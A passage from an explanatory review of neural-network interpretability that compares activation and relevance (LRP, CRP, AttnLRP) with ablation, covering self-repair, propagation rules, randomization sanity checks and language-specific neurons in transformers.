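Melander and colleagues repeated the removal test on a vision transformer, a different type of image network, with similar but weaker results. In the deeper half of that network, removing the channels that the activation modes most associated with a class unexpectedly hurt *other* classes more than the class itself. They suggest that these channels represent the class while opposing it, much as some inhibitory neurons in the brain suppress the feature they respond to.

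This is the best evidence here that strong activation is a poor guide to a unit's effect on the output. But it compares groups of channels, so it doesn't show how often activation is misleading for a single unit. Melander and colleagues also kept only the positive contributions when they built the modes, which selects channels that support the class. Activations have no equivalent sign to select by. And a contribution is an estimate of a unit's effect on the output, so we should expect it to predict the result of a removal better than a measure that doesn't take the output into account.

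The contributions also came from integrated gradients, not LRP. Melander and colleagues call contributions a direct causal measure. That is too strong, because in the (8, 9) example a unit with a contribution of zero was keeping the output at zero.

### A simulation in which the right answer is known

In a trained network, nobody knows for certain which units the network uses, so researchers can only compare one measure with another. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) gets around this with an artificial network of 32 units. Each unit detects one short DNA pattern. The patterns of units 1–16 affect the quantities that the network is supposed to predict, and the researchers wired the outputs to use units 1–8 and 17–24. This gives four groups of eight:

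| Units | Pattern affects the true answer | Network uses the unit | Found with activations | Found with CRP relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9–16 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 17–24 (shortcuts) | No | Yes | No | No |
| 25–32 | No | No | No | No |

The last two columns come from a statistical test of whether a unit's score helps predict the true answer, given the scores of all the other units. The test found every informative unit when the scores were activations, whether or not the network used the unit, but only the informative units that the network used when the scores were relevance. In the basic version of the simulation, it detected nearly all of these used units once there were 2,000 or more sequences.

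This confirms that activation shows what a unit detects, while relevance shows how the network uses it. The researchers also ranked the units by average relevance without any test, and this ranking selected shortcuts as well as informative units. They count the shortcuts as errors, but the network does use them, so the ranking was right about what those units contribute to the output.

The simulation is an easy case for relevance because the outputs add up the units. No ReLU after the tested layer can switch off and no paths can cancel, so relevance and ablation would agree. In one version, pairs of units are redundant because they detect patterns that usually occur together. With few sequences, the test could rarely attribute the information to one unit of a pair, but it almost always found the pair as a group. The researchers therefore warn that failing to detect a unit isn't evidence that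 it carries no information.

### Self-repair

In some networks, later layers make up for a removed unit, which is called self-repair or the Hydra effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) illustrates this with a component that adds $x$ to the output and a later part of the network that responds to $x$. Removing the component leaves the output unchanged in two cases. In the first, which the paper calls erasure, the later part always cancels $x$, so the component never affected the output. In the second, the later part does nothing while the component is present and supplies $x$ when the component is removed.

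Relevance can tell these apart. With erasure, the component has one path of $x$ and another of $-x$, which cancel under the basic rule. For self-repair, let $p$ be the component, $u$ the value it is meant to supply, and $b$ its backup:

$$y = p + b, \qquad b = \max(0,\; u - p)$$

If $p = u = 1$, the backup $b$ is off and $y = 1$. Here $p$ has a relevance of 1, but removing it switches $b$ on and leaves $y$ at 1. The activation, relevance and single-ablation effect of $b$ are all zero, so none of the three measures detects it. The positive-only rule doesn't help in this case, because an inactive unit has no relevance to divide.

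The best-studied case is in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, components that move information between words, help to write the correct name. Gong and colleagues report that removing all three lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

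To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measured each head's ablation effect in the intact model and again after removing the three main heads, then looked for heads whose effect had grown. They scored the method by the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so guessing gives 0.5. Their method scored 0.94, compared with 0.60 for single ablation and 0.67 for the best gradient-based method using only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general.

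Self-repair also occurs outside language models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) finds it in an image network after whole blocks of layers are removed, and uses disturbances of equal size to show that the repair depends on what the block had computed. In models for tabular data, *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports cases where performance drops right after a skipped layer and recovers in later layers. But in one of these models, TabPFN(2.5), performance usually didn't recover when an early layer was changed.

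Researchers disagree about how the backups work. Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant until something fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that some later components counteract an earlier one all the time, and that removing the earlier one ends this opposition rather than switching anything on. They tested this in four language models by weakening a component's signal in steps and measuring how the later components responded. Of 81 later components, 68 responded in proportion to how much the signal was weakened, and 52 of those opposed the signal. In GPT-2 small, the same was true of seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach.

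Whether relevance agrees with ablation depends on how self-repair works. Suppose a unit $p = 10$ adds its activation to the output, and a later unit $r = 10 - 0.8p$ partly cancels it. The output $p + r$ is 12. Removing $p$ raises $r$ from 2 to 10, so the output falls only to 10, an effect of 2. The basic rule also assigns $p$ a relevance of $10 - 8 = 2$, because it subtracts the 8 that $p$ removes through $r$. Relevance and ablation therefore agree when self-repair is constant opposition like this. If self-repair comes instead from a backup unit that stays inactive until $p$ is removed and then replaces it, relevance still counts $p$'s full contribution, even though ablating $p$ doesn't change the output.

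Ahmad and colleagues found a linear response only within the range of values the component normally takes. Zero ablation can set the component to a value outside that range, where a backup might still switch on, so both accounts could be right, but about different components.

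## Whether the difference comes from the network or from the propagation rule

A unit's activation comes directly from the forward pass, but its relevance depends on the chosen propagation rule. When a strongly activated unit receives little relevance, the network may make little use of it, or the rule may divide credit in a way that leaves it out. The basic rule is the best place to start distinguishing these explanations, because in a ReLU network its result doesn't depend on any decision about how to divide credit.

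### The basic rule and the gradient

As we saw earlier, a unit's multiplier under the basic rule is the weighted sum of the multipliers of the active units it feeds. The chain rule of calculus gives the gradient of the output $f$ in the same form:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$$

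Both calculations start with 1 at the chosen output and repeat the same step, so they give the same numbers in every layer. The multiplier is the gradient, and

$$R_i = a_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}$$

Gibaru and Nyiri prove this equality for hidden units as well as inputs, and for networks that also contain max-pooling. It holds only if the bias stays in the denominator. If $z_j = 6$ and the bias contributes 1, leaving out the bias means dividing by 5 instead of 6, which makes the message 20% too large to match the gradient. The equality also fails in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer image network whose hidden values can be negative.

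The gradient at a hidden unit depends only on the function that the later layers compute. So if a strongly active unit has zero relevance under the basic rule, slightly changing its activation would not affect the output.

Other rules don't have this guarantee. If two units $g_1$ and $g_2$ both have activation 1 and the output is $y = g_1 + g_2 = 2$, the positive-only rule gives each a relevance of 1. If the connection from $g_1$ instead passes through two intermediate units, $u = 2g_1$ and $v = g_1$, with $y = u - v + g_2$, the function is the same. But the positive contributions are then 2 and 1, so $g_1$ gets 1.33 and $g_2$ gets 0.67. The basic rule still gives 1 and 1. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that LRP can depend on how a network is written. Before calculating relevance, they merge each batch-normalization layer, which rescales activations, into a neighbouring layer.

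### Why gradients are noisy

The drawback of the basic rule is that gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like random noise. A unit's gradient is a sum over all its open paths to the output. Some paths are positive and some negative, so the sum can be small compared with its terms. Deeper networks have more paths and more ReLUs that can open or close them. Suppose the positive paths add up to 100 and the negative ones to −98, which gives a gradient of 2. If a small change in the image switches off a ReLU that carried 5 of the positive total, the gradient becomes −3.

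Gibaru and Nyiri show how much the propagation rule matters for pixels. On VGG-16, half of the basic rule's relevance was negative, and the sign alternated from pixel to pixel. They then blurred 200 photographs patch by patch, once starting with the most relevant patch and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. A higher value means the relevance map better predicts what the score depends on. The basic rule got 0.053, barely better than a random map (−0.001), while the positive-only rule got 0.431.

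Part of the basic rule's poor result comes from summing relevance within patches, where positive and negative values cancel. The result is also for pixels, which all 13 convolutional layers separate from the output. A unit in a late layer has far fewer switches between it and the output, so its gradient should be less noisy.

### What the other rules change

The epsilon rule adds the small constant mentioned earlier to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$:

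$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

For an active unit, this multiplies every message of the basic rule by $z_j/(z_j+\varepsilon)$. The factor is close to 1 when the later unit is strongly active and close to 0 when it is barely active.

The gamma rule keeps the negative weights but gives the positive ones extra influence. With $w^+$ for a weight if it is positive and zero otherwise,

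$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k a_k\,(w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^+)}\,R_j$$

With $\gamma = 0$, the gamma rule is the basic rule, and as $\gamma$ grows, it approaches the positive-only rule. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) presents the gamma and alpha-beta rules as modifications of the epsilon rule that treat positive and negative weights differently.

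The table applies each rule to one later unit that has no bias. Its three inputs contribute 6, 3 and −8, so its activation is 1. Its relevance is also 1.

| Rule | Input contributing 6 | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing −8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | 3 | −8 | 1 |
| Epsilon ($\varepsilon = 0.25$) | 4.8 | 2.4 | −6.4 | 0.8 |
| Gamma ($\gamma = 1$) | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta ($\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$) | 1.33 | 0.67 | −1 | 1 |
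| Positive-only | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Flat | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

Under every rule except the flat rule, the first input gets twice as much relevance as the second. The rules differ most in how much positive and negative relevance the step creates. The basic rule turns 1 unit of relevance into 9 positive and 8 negative units, and if this happens in layer after layer, the final result is a small difference between very large numbers. The epsilon rule limits this growth by not conserving relevance. Xiong and colleagues note that the gamma rule limits it while still conserving relevance.

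For the positive-only rule, we can write the multiplier in the same form as the gradient. If $z_j^+$ is the sum of the excitatory contributions to unit *j*, then

$$c_i = \sum_j w_{ij}^+\,\frac{a_j}{z_j^+}\,c_j$$

The sum no longer includes the negative weights, and a fraction between 0 and 1 has replaced the ReLU's on-off switch. Gibaru and Nyiri describe this fraction as the share of the excitatory input that survives inhibition. In the table it is 1/9. The fraction falls gradually to zero as inhibition increases, which is why this rule is much less noisy.

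### Relevance that ends up in the biases

Rules also differ in how much relevance the biases absorb as it is propagated back to the input. In Gibaru and Nyiri's test on VGG-16, the biases absorbed 92% of the output score under the basic rule, 32% under a version of the alpha-beta rule and 16% under the positive-only rule. Under the basic rule, the pixels' relevance added up to only 8% of the score because the positive and negative values almost cancelled.

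Under the basic rule, a unit's relevance is its activation times the gradient, however much relevance the biases absorb, so a figure like 92% doesn't mean that the biases took relevance away from the units. But no convention for handling biases is right in every case. Suppose a later ReLU unit has only one input and its relevance equals its activation. If the input contributes 1 and the bias is 9, the activation is 10. Keeping the bias in the denominator gives the input a relevance of 1, and leaving it out gives 10. Removing the input lowers the activation by 1, so keeping the bias gives the better answer. If the input contributes 10 and the bias is −9, the activation is 1. Keeping the bias gives the input a relevance of 10, and leaving it out gives 1. Removing the input lowers the activation only from 1 to 0, so leaving the bias out gives the better answer.

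DeepLIFT avoids the problem by comparing an input with a reference, because the bias is the same for both and cancels in the difference. As *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* explains, the relevances then add up exactly to the change in the output, though they now depend on the choice of reference.

### Repeated positive-only steps

The most serious criticism of the less noisy rules comes from *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019), which argues that relevance in early layers can stop depending on the output it is supposed to explain.

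If we list the relevances of a layer as a vector, one backward step of the positive-only rule multiplies that vector by a matrix. Each column contains the shares of one later unit's relevance that go to each of its inputs. These shares are never negative and add up to one. Going back through many layers means multiplying many such matrices together.

Suppose each layer has two units, and each later unit passes 0.6 of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 0.4 to the other unit in the layer below. We start with all the relevance on the first unit in one case and all of it on the second unit in the other.

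| Steps back | Relevance starting from (1, 0) | Relevance starting from (0, 1) | Difference for each unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.2 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.04 |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.008 |

Each step averages the two units' relevances, which shrinks the difference between them to a fifth. After three steps, it is hard to tell which case was the starting point.

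Sixt and colleagues prove that this happens much more generally. As more non-negative matrices are multiplied together, their product approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers can then change the overall size or sign of the early relevance, but not how it is distributed. The theorem requires the sequence of matrices to have a limit, and it excludes limits with an all-zero column or two orthogonal columns. It describes an infinite product, so how close the product in a real network comes to rank one has to be measured.

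Negative shares can prevent the collapse. Suppose each later unit gives a share of 1.5 to the unit below it and −0.5 to the other, as the basic rule would for contributions of 3 and −1. The shares still add up to one, but the difference doubles at each step, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. Negative shares therefore let the basic rule preserve information about the output, but they also make it amplify noise.

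To measure the effect, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance in a late layer with two random vectors, passed both back through the network and compared their directions. They did this for 200 photographs on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Every LRP rule they tested except the basic rule made the two vectors almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, except that the alpha-beta rule with α = 5 and β = 4 had a weaker effect on VGG-16. The vectors also converged with the common choice of α = 2 and β = 1, so a few negative shares aren't enough to prevent this. They did not converge with DeepLIFT, because its rule lets positive and negative contributions influence each other.

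Heat maps for the correct class and a randomly chosen class were almost identical under the converging methods. Gibaru and Nyiri found the same in 2026 when they compared heat maps for VGG-16's top two classes on 50 photographs. The rank correlation between the two pixel maps was 1.00 for the positive-only rule and 0.76 for the basic rule.

How much the collapse affects a hidden unit's relevance depends on the unit's depth, because relevance reaches the last hidden layer after one propagation step and the first after nearly all of them. After the collapse, a strongly activated early unit can still have low relevance, but that low relevance reflects how the middle layers process the unit's output, regardless of which class is being explained.

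### Randomization tests and their critics

Sixt and colleagues built on a test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The test replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back toward the input, and checks whether the heat maps change. A map that stays the same can't be explaining what the network has learned.

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether attribution maps change when a network's layers are given random weights. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU on the way back, failed because its maps barely changed however many layers were randomized. With gradient times input, a picture of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs were scrambled, and the rank correlation with the original map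 fell to about zero almost immediately. Similarly, a hidden unit's relevance is its activation times a multiplier, so relevance with its signs removed can resemble the activations even if the multipliers are meaningless.

Sixt and colleagues tested the positive-only rule, which Adebayo and colleagues had not, and found that its maps on VGG-16 stayed nearly the same even when they randomized convolutional layers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that methods that leave the gradient unmodified respond to randomization.

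Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had developed LRP, reply in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test is a poor way to rank methods. One of their arguments is that the usual similarity score favors noise. Two maps of random noise have almost nothing in common, so a method that produced only noise would do very well on the test.

Randomizing the later layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the early layers don't respond to a feature, it stays irrelevant whatever the later layers do. In a ResNet, the skip connections also carry the signal around the randomized weights, and Binder and colleagues found that the class scores before and after randomizing one layer were clearly correlated. So a faithful explanation should stay partly the same.

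For their third argument, Binder and colleagues consider two groups of units that connect to a later unit with random weights, where every unit in one group is at least *K* times as active as any in the other. They derive the probability that the weaker group contributes more than the stronger one, given that the stronger group's contribution is positive. For *K* = 10, this probability is at most about 3% if the groups are the same size, but it can reach 25% if there are 100 weak units for every strong one. So without any training, high activation usually goes with a high contribution, at least for groups of units. If a strongly active filter contributes little in a trained network, the learned weights are probably the reason.

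In tests on 1,000 photographs and three networks, Binder and colleagues blurred the image regions that each method ranked highest. Several versions of LRP predicted the fall in the class score much better than the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients did. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result of a randomization test depends on the task. When the images contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed.

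These replies weaken the randomization test but not the rank-one result. Sixt and colleagues' measurement of random relevance vectors keeps the trained weights and doesn't use the similarity score that rewards noise. Binder and colleagues themselves accept that an explanation should change when the model changes. The blurring tests are also inconclusive, because most of these photographs show a single object, so a map that finds the object will do well even if it would look the same for every class. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such maps represent the input information that a decision uses and don't score each input. This interpretation fits both sets of results.

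### Different rules for different layers

People usually compromise by changing the rule with depth. Near the output, the signal must preserve class information, and there are too few layers for much noise to build up, so the basic or epsilon rule works well. Noise is a bigger problem in the long stack of convolutional layers, so people use the positive-only or gamma rule there.

Using the basic rule for the dense layers and a different rule for the convolutional layers is sensible, but it works better in some networks than in others. VGG-16 ends in three dense layers, and Sixt and colleagues confirm that using the basic rule there makes the heat maps respond to randomization again. Even so, convergence starts as soon as the convolutional layers begin. The dense layers can brighten or darken whole areas of the map, but not change the details within them. Mixing the rules didn't solve the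 problem in ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer.

No combination of propagation rules is best for every network. Gibaru and Nyiri tried a rule in which more active units send a larger share of their relevance to their excitatory inputs. It did slightly worse than the positive-only rule on VGG-16 (0.419 against 0.431), but it was the most faithful rule they tested on ConvNeXt-Tiny. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) therefore says that researchers should justify the rule they choose for each layer.

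*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) chooses its propagation rules by experiment. For each model of gene activity, it removes genes in order of relevance and keeps the combination of rules that best predicts the effect on the output. LRP then scored higher than every other method, but this comparison somewhat favours LRP because the same kind of test had selected its rules. A separate check on a model that predicts how cells respond to perturbations is more convincing. Disabling the channel that carries the perturbation reduced the model's accuracy, measured as a correlation, from 0.506 to 0.035. The relevance of the perturbation had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the resulting changes in output.

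Even this check covers one large channel, not individual hidden units. Xiong and colleagues tested pairs of units, but most other recent comparisons of LRP rules score pixels or genes, and a rule that ranks pixels well could still rank hidden units badly.

### Which rules produced the CRP results

Achtibat and colleagues obtained all their results on VGG-16 and ResNets using the epsilon rule in dense layers, the positive-only rule in convolutional layers, and the flat rule in the first convolutional layer to smooth the pixel map. They say that other methods of backward attribution would also work within CRP but give different measurements. No published study appears to have repeated their comparison of activation and relevance under several rules.

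A unit's position in the network shows whether a result about it depends on the positive-only rule. The four button filters are in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Only max-pooling and the dense layers lie between them and the output, so their relevance comes from the epsilon rule and is close to activation times gradient. The positive-only rule therefore did not produce the negative relevance of filter 357 for "remote control", and the rank-one collapse has not begun at that layer. The test in which removing 14 of 512 filters cut the network's confidence by 85% doesn't involve the positive-only rule either, so it supports only the use of the epsilon rule for late units.

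The two correlations between activation and relevance are much more likely to change with the propagation rule, because they come from an intermediate layer of a ResNet, where relevance has already passed through several positive-only layers. The relevance of the two colour filters in the first layer of the bird classifier is the most likely to change. If that network behaves like ResNet-50, the relevance of filter 55 on yellow patches shows that later layers pick up yellow, but not that yellow matters for the particular species.

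### One network under four rules

The small network from earlier, with $h_1 = 10$ and $h_2 = 2$, shows what can change and what can stay the same. Its outputs were $A = 0.1k_1 + 2k_2$, $B = k_1 - 0.5k_2$ and $C = 5k_2 - k_1$. The table gives the relevances of $h_1$ and $h_2$, in that order. (Where a unit has no inhibitory inputs, the alpha-beta rule here divides all its relevance among the excitatory ones.)

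| Rule | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5 and 12 | 9 and −3 | 0 and 30 |
| Gamma ($\gamma = 1$) | 5 and 12 | 7.1 and −1.1 | 4.3 and 25.7 |
| Alpha-beta ($\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$) | 5 and 12 | 10.5 and −4.5 | −15 and 45 |
| Positive-only | 5 and 12 | 6 and 0 | 7.5 and 22.5 |

Although $h_2$ is only a fifth as active as $h_1$, it has more relevance for A and C under all four rules, and less relevance for B. The weights of the later layers produce this difference between activation and relevance, and changing the rule doesn't remove it. Only the flat rule assigns any relevance to a unit whose onward paths are all switched off.

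The exact relevance of $h_1$ for C, however, depends on the propagation rule. It is zero under the basic rule, positive under two others and negative under the fourth. Removing $h_1$ leaves C at 30, so zero is correct here, but only because no ReLU switches on or off. A claim that a strongly active unit has no relevance, or counts against a class, therefore needs support from a second rule or an ablation, unless the unit is close enough to the output for its gradient to be reliable.

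## Attention, gates and sparse features in language models

In the networks discussed so far, a later unit adds up its inputs. Transformers, used in today's language models, also multiply activations by one another. One unit can therefore reduce the signal another passes on without switching off a ReLU.

A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Both blocks read the stream and add their results to it. After the last layer, the model uses the stream to score every possible next token.

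The hidden units here are mostly neurons in the feed-forward blocks. Each neuron multiplies its output vector, a fixed list of numbers, by its activation and adds the result to the stream, where it is available to every later block.

### Multiplying activations

In many recent models, the feed-forward block computes two values for each neuron, a gate *g* and a second value *u*, and the neuron outputs their product. When $u = 50$, the product is 0.5 if $g = 0.01$ and 50 if $g = 1$. The activation of *u* is the same in both cases, so activation maximization can't distinguish them.

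For each token, an attention block calculates attention weights for the tokens it can read. These weights are positive and add up to one, and the block multiplies what it takes from each token by that token's weight. A unit with an activation of 50 at a token with a weight of 0.01 therefore contributes only 0.5.

The LRP rules from the earlier sections divide up sums, so a product needs a rule of its own. For the product of 0.5, the options include:

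| Method | Credit to $g = 0.01$ | Credit to $u = 50$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Removing each factor alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Equal split | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The gradient with respect to *u* is *g*, so activation times gradient gives *u* a credit of 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. It gives *g* the same credit. Removing either factor does lower the product by 0.5, but adding the two credits counts that 0.5 twice, so the total is twice the output. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) extend LRP to transformers with a rule that splits the credit equally, which gives each factor 0.25 here. They show that this split is also the Shapley value when the baseline is zero.

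Under either rule, the multiplier of *u* depends on *g*. It is 0.01 with the gradient and 0.005 with the equal split. A gate can change a unit's multiplier gradually and to any value, whereas a neighbour in a ReLU network under the basic rule can change it only by switching a later unit on or off. With the equal split, the same activation of *u* has a relevance of 0.25 when $g = 0.01$ and 25 when $g = 1$.

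Relevance scores don't capture the gate's blocking effect, just as they didn't capture suppression. The gate gets a positive score of 0.25, even though its low value keeps the product from reaching 50. If *g* is exactly zero, both factors have zero relevance, and the scores don't show that the gate was blocking a strongly active unit.

The equal split also gives different results for different ways of writing the same network. Suppose three factors 2, 2 and 3 multiply to 12. If the network multiplies the two 2s first, the 3 gets 6 of the 12 and each 2 gets 3. If it multiplies the second 2 by the 3 first, the first 2 gets 6 and the other two factors get 3 each. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that AttnLRP's rule for products has this problem and confirms it in linear attention, which has no softmax and so allows either order of multiplication.

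### Normalization and softmax

A transformer normalizes the stream before each block reads it by dividing the values by their typical size. If the stream has two values, 1 and 7, the mean of their squares is 25, so the network divides both by the square root, 5, and gets 0.2 and 1.4.

Activation times gradient then gives a misleading explanation of the output of 1.4. The unit with activation 7 gets 0.028 and the other gets −0.028, so the total is zero. Doubling both values would leave the output unchanged, and increasing the 7 slightly has almost no effect because the divisor increases with it. But setting the 7 to zero would lower the output from 1.4 to 0, so the strongly active unit in this example has almost no relevance only because of the method.

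AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant, an idea from the earlier method CP-LRP, and so assigns the whole 1.4 to the unit with activation 7. Achtibat and colleagues note that without this step, the bias term in their calculation would absorb about 99% of the relevance at every normalization. The distortion is smaller for a unit that makes up little of the stream, because removing one neuron among thousands barely changes the divisor.

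The attention weights come from a softmax. For each pair of tokens, the block compares a list of numbers from the reading token (the query) with one from the token it reads (the key), which gives a score $x_i$. The softmax turns the scores into weights $s_i$. AttnLRP passes relevance from the weights back to the scores as follows:

$$s_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_k e^{x_k}}, \qquad R_{x_i} = x_i\Big(R_{s_i} - s_i\sum_j R_{s_j}\Big)$$

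This is again activation times gradient, with a bias term absorbing the remaining relevance. Achtibat and colleagues argue that the softmax contains something like a bias, because it gives every token an equal positive weight when all the scores are zero.

The softmax rule can assign very little relevance to a very high score, even when the output depends on it. Suppose two tokens have scores of 10 and 0, so the first gets an attention weight of about 0.99995. If the value at the first token is 1 and the value at the second is 0, the output is almost 1. The equal split gives the attention weight half of this as relevance, about 0.5, but the softmax rule passes only about 0.0002 on to the score of 10. Yet lowering that score to 0 would cut the output in half. The score gets little relevance because it is so high that small changes to it barely affect the output. Achtibat and colleagues discuss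 this problem and point out that, in attention, relevance can still flow back through the values.

CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants. Units that contribute only to queries and keys therefore get zero relevance on every input, even if they strongly affect which tokens the model attends to. The zero results from this convention, so it isn't evidence about how the network uses those units.

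Feed-forward blocks often replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as SiLU. For any function with one input and one output, AttnLRP assigns all of the output's relevance to the input. This differs from using the gradient, since SiLU's slope is zero at an input of about −1.28, where its output is −0.28. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks, so their scores are a poor basis for claims about feed-forward neurons.

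### How well the rules work on language models

Achtibat and colleagues tested the rules on LLaMa 2-7b, a language model with seven billion parameters. They used the same kind of test as Gibaru and Nyiri's pixel test, but replaced input tokens instead of blurring patches. Higher numbers are again better.

| Method | Film reviews | Next word in Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.01 | −0.07 |
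| Activation times gradient | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention weights combined with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Activation times gradient does barely better than chance, as the basic rule did for pixels. The improvement from CP-LRP to AttnLRP is large in this model and larger in Mixtral 8x7b, which has extra gates that send each token to different groups of neurons. When Mixtral answered questions about a text, the most relevant token was part of the correct answer 96% of the time with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. For Flan-T5-XL, which has only standard attention layers, the figures were 94% and 91%. For an image transformer, the gamma rule made a much bigger difference than the treatment of the softmax. CP-LRP scored 2.53 without the gamma rule and 6.06 with it, while AttnLRP scored 6.19 with it.

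These scores are for input tokens, but Achtibat and colleagues give a few examples for hidden neurons in a small model, Phi-1.5. Asked where the ice bear lives, the model answers "Arctic", and one neuron in layer 17 is especially relevant to that answer. The sentences that activate it most are about cold temperatures, and its output vector raises the scores of words like "freezing" and "Arctic". Here, activation and relevance lead to the same description of the neuron. When the researchers switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron for sweets, the model placed the bears among the "sugary treats of the candy store". Because they changed both neurons at once, this doesn't show how much the original answer depended on the first.

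### Few later neurons read each unit

Every later block can read what a neuron adds to the residual stream, but it may not respond to it. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, measured how much earlier components contribute to each feed-forward neuron. If component *s* has activation $c_s$ and output vector $u_s$, and neuron *i* has input weights $w_i$, then the contribution is

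$$\frac{c_s \,\langle w_i, u_s\rangle}{Z}$$

where *Z* is the divisor from the normalization and $\langle w_i, u_s\rangle$ is the dot product, which measures how far the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It plays the part of the connection weight in an ordinary network.

Knittel and Pfister found that most of these dot products are close to zero. To test whether the small ones matter, they ranked the earlier components for each neuron by how much their contributions varied across texts, kept the actual activations of the highest-ranked components, and replaced the other activations with their averages. In most layers of four GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B, keeping 5% of the components was enough to tell whether the neuron would be active. The probability of ranking a randomly chosen active case above an inactive one stayed above 0.9. Keeping a random 25% of the components gave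 only about 0.70 to 0.86 in the middle layers.

Ranking components only by how much their activations varied, ignoring the dot products, did markedly worse than the full method in every model. Ranking by the dot products alone did almost as well as the full method in three of the five models. How much a unit's activation varies is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a particular later neuron.

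If each neuron depends on 5% of the components before it, then the average component matters to 5% of the neurons after it, though some may matter to many more and others to almost none. If only a few feed-forward neurons depend on a strongly active unit, it can get relevance through them only if they are relevant themselves. It could still get relevance through attention blocks or directly from the output, since both also take input from the residual stream. Knittel and Pfister counted only the components that each neuron depends on, so we don't know how common it is for a unit to matter to almost no later neurons.

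Like any mean ablation, their method also misses units whose contribution is important but constant. Small errors add up when the replacement is applied in every layer at once. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, choosing components separately for each neuron lost its advantage over ranking by activation alone once the share kept fell to between 25% and 15%. The largest model they tested had 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

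### Neurons for languages and cultures

Researchers looking for language-specific neurons have compared selecting them by activation with selecting them by relevance. The activation-based method, LAPE, selects neurons that are active much more often in one language than in others. Le and Li (2026) object in *CRANE* that such a neuron may respond to Vietnamese even though the model can understand Vietnamese without it.

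CRANE uses AttnLRP to calculate the relevance of every feed-forward neuron on many texts in each language. It then calculates the kurtosis of each neuron's relevance scores, which is high when a few scores are much more extreme than the rest. It selects neurons whose kurtosis is unusually high for one language compared with the others. Le and Li set the selected neurons to zero in LLaMA2-7B and tested the model on multiple-choice questions. They zeroed the same number of neurons for each method. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the language they were trying to impair.

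| Target language | Original accuracy | Selected by activation (LAPE) | Selected by relevance (CRANE) | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.8% | 0.0 | −11.0 | −3.3 |
| Chinese | 34.7% | −0.6 | −1.6 | −3.1 |
| Vietnamese | 37.2% | +1.1 | −14.9 | −1.2 |

For English and Vietnamese, the neurons selected by relevance affect accuracy far more than those selected by activation. Intervening on the neurons selected by relevance for Vietnamese lowered Vietnamese accuracy to 22.3%, no better than guessing among four answers. It also lowered English accuracy by 10.6 points and Chinese by 6.5, so these neurons are only partly specific to Vietnamese.

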